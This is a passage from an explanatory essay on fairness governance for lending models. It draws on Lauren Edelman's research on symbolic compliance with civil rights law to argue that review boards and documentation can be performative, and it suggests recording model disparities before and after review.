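If the board meets once a month and the lender updates its models every week, the board will either delay most updates or leave them unreviewed. Like many ethics teams, it could also see models too late and be unable to stop a launch.

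### When compliance is only a symbol

A review board, a datasheet or a workshop can also protect a company's reputation without protecting anyone else. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this problem in American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but didn't define it, so employers could largely decide what counted as compliance. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman examined employers' responses using a survey of 346 organisations. Many created visible signs of effort, such as written policies and equal opportunity offices, but an employer could have both and still promote the same people as before.

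In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges gradually came to treat such policies and procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without checking whether they worked. Employers thus helped set the standard by which courts judged them. This makes symbolic compliance hard to eliminate, because a company with the right paperwork may face no penalty for failing to fix the problem.

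Companies promise to treat people fairly without saying what that means, and much of the evidence about their models comes from their own staff. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos warn that compliance can become "performative" when staff see a requirement as paperwork for auditors. US lenders' searches for fairer models carry a similar risk, because lenders have little reason to search harder if regulators accept a memo about the search as proof that it was done properly.

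Edelman thought some of these structures could be useful. An equal opportunity office can employ somebody who takes the job seriously, and staff can use a written policy to hold managers to their promises. The data scientist who got fairness questions added to a compulsory privacy form found allies by doing so. The same form could be only symbolic at one company but lead to real changes at another.

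Outsiders can more easily tell whether a review board improves fairness if the company records what happened after each review. Suppose a board approves all 100 models it examines in a year without changes. The models may all have been fair, the teams may have fixed them beforehand because they knew the board would look, or the board may never have been willing to refuse. Outsiders can't distinguish these explanations from the number of approvals, but they could if the company recorded the disparities in its models before the board existed, when teams submitted them, and after launch.
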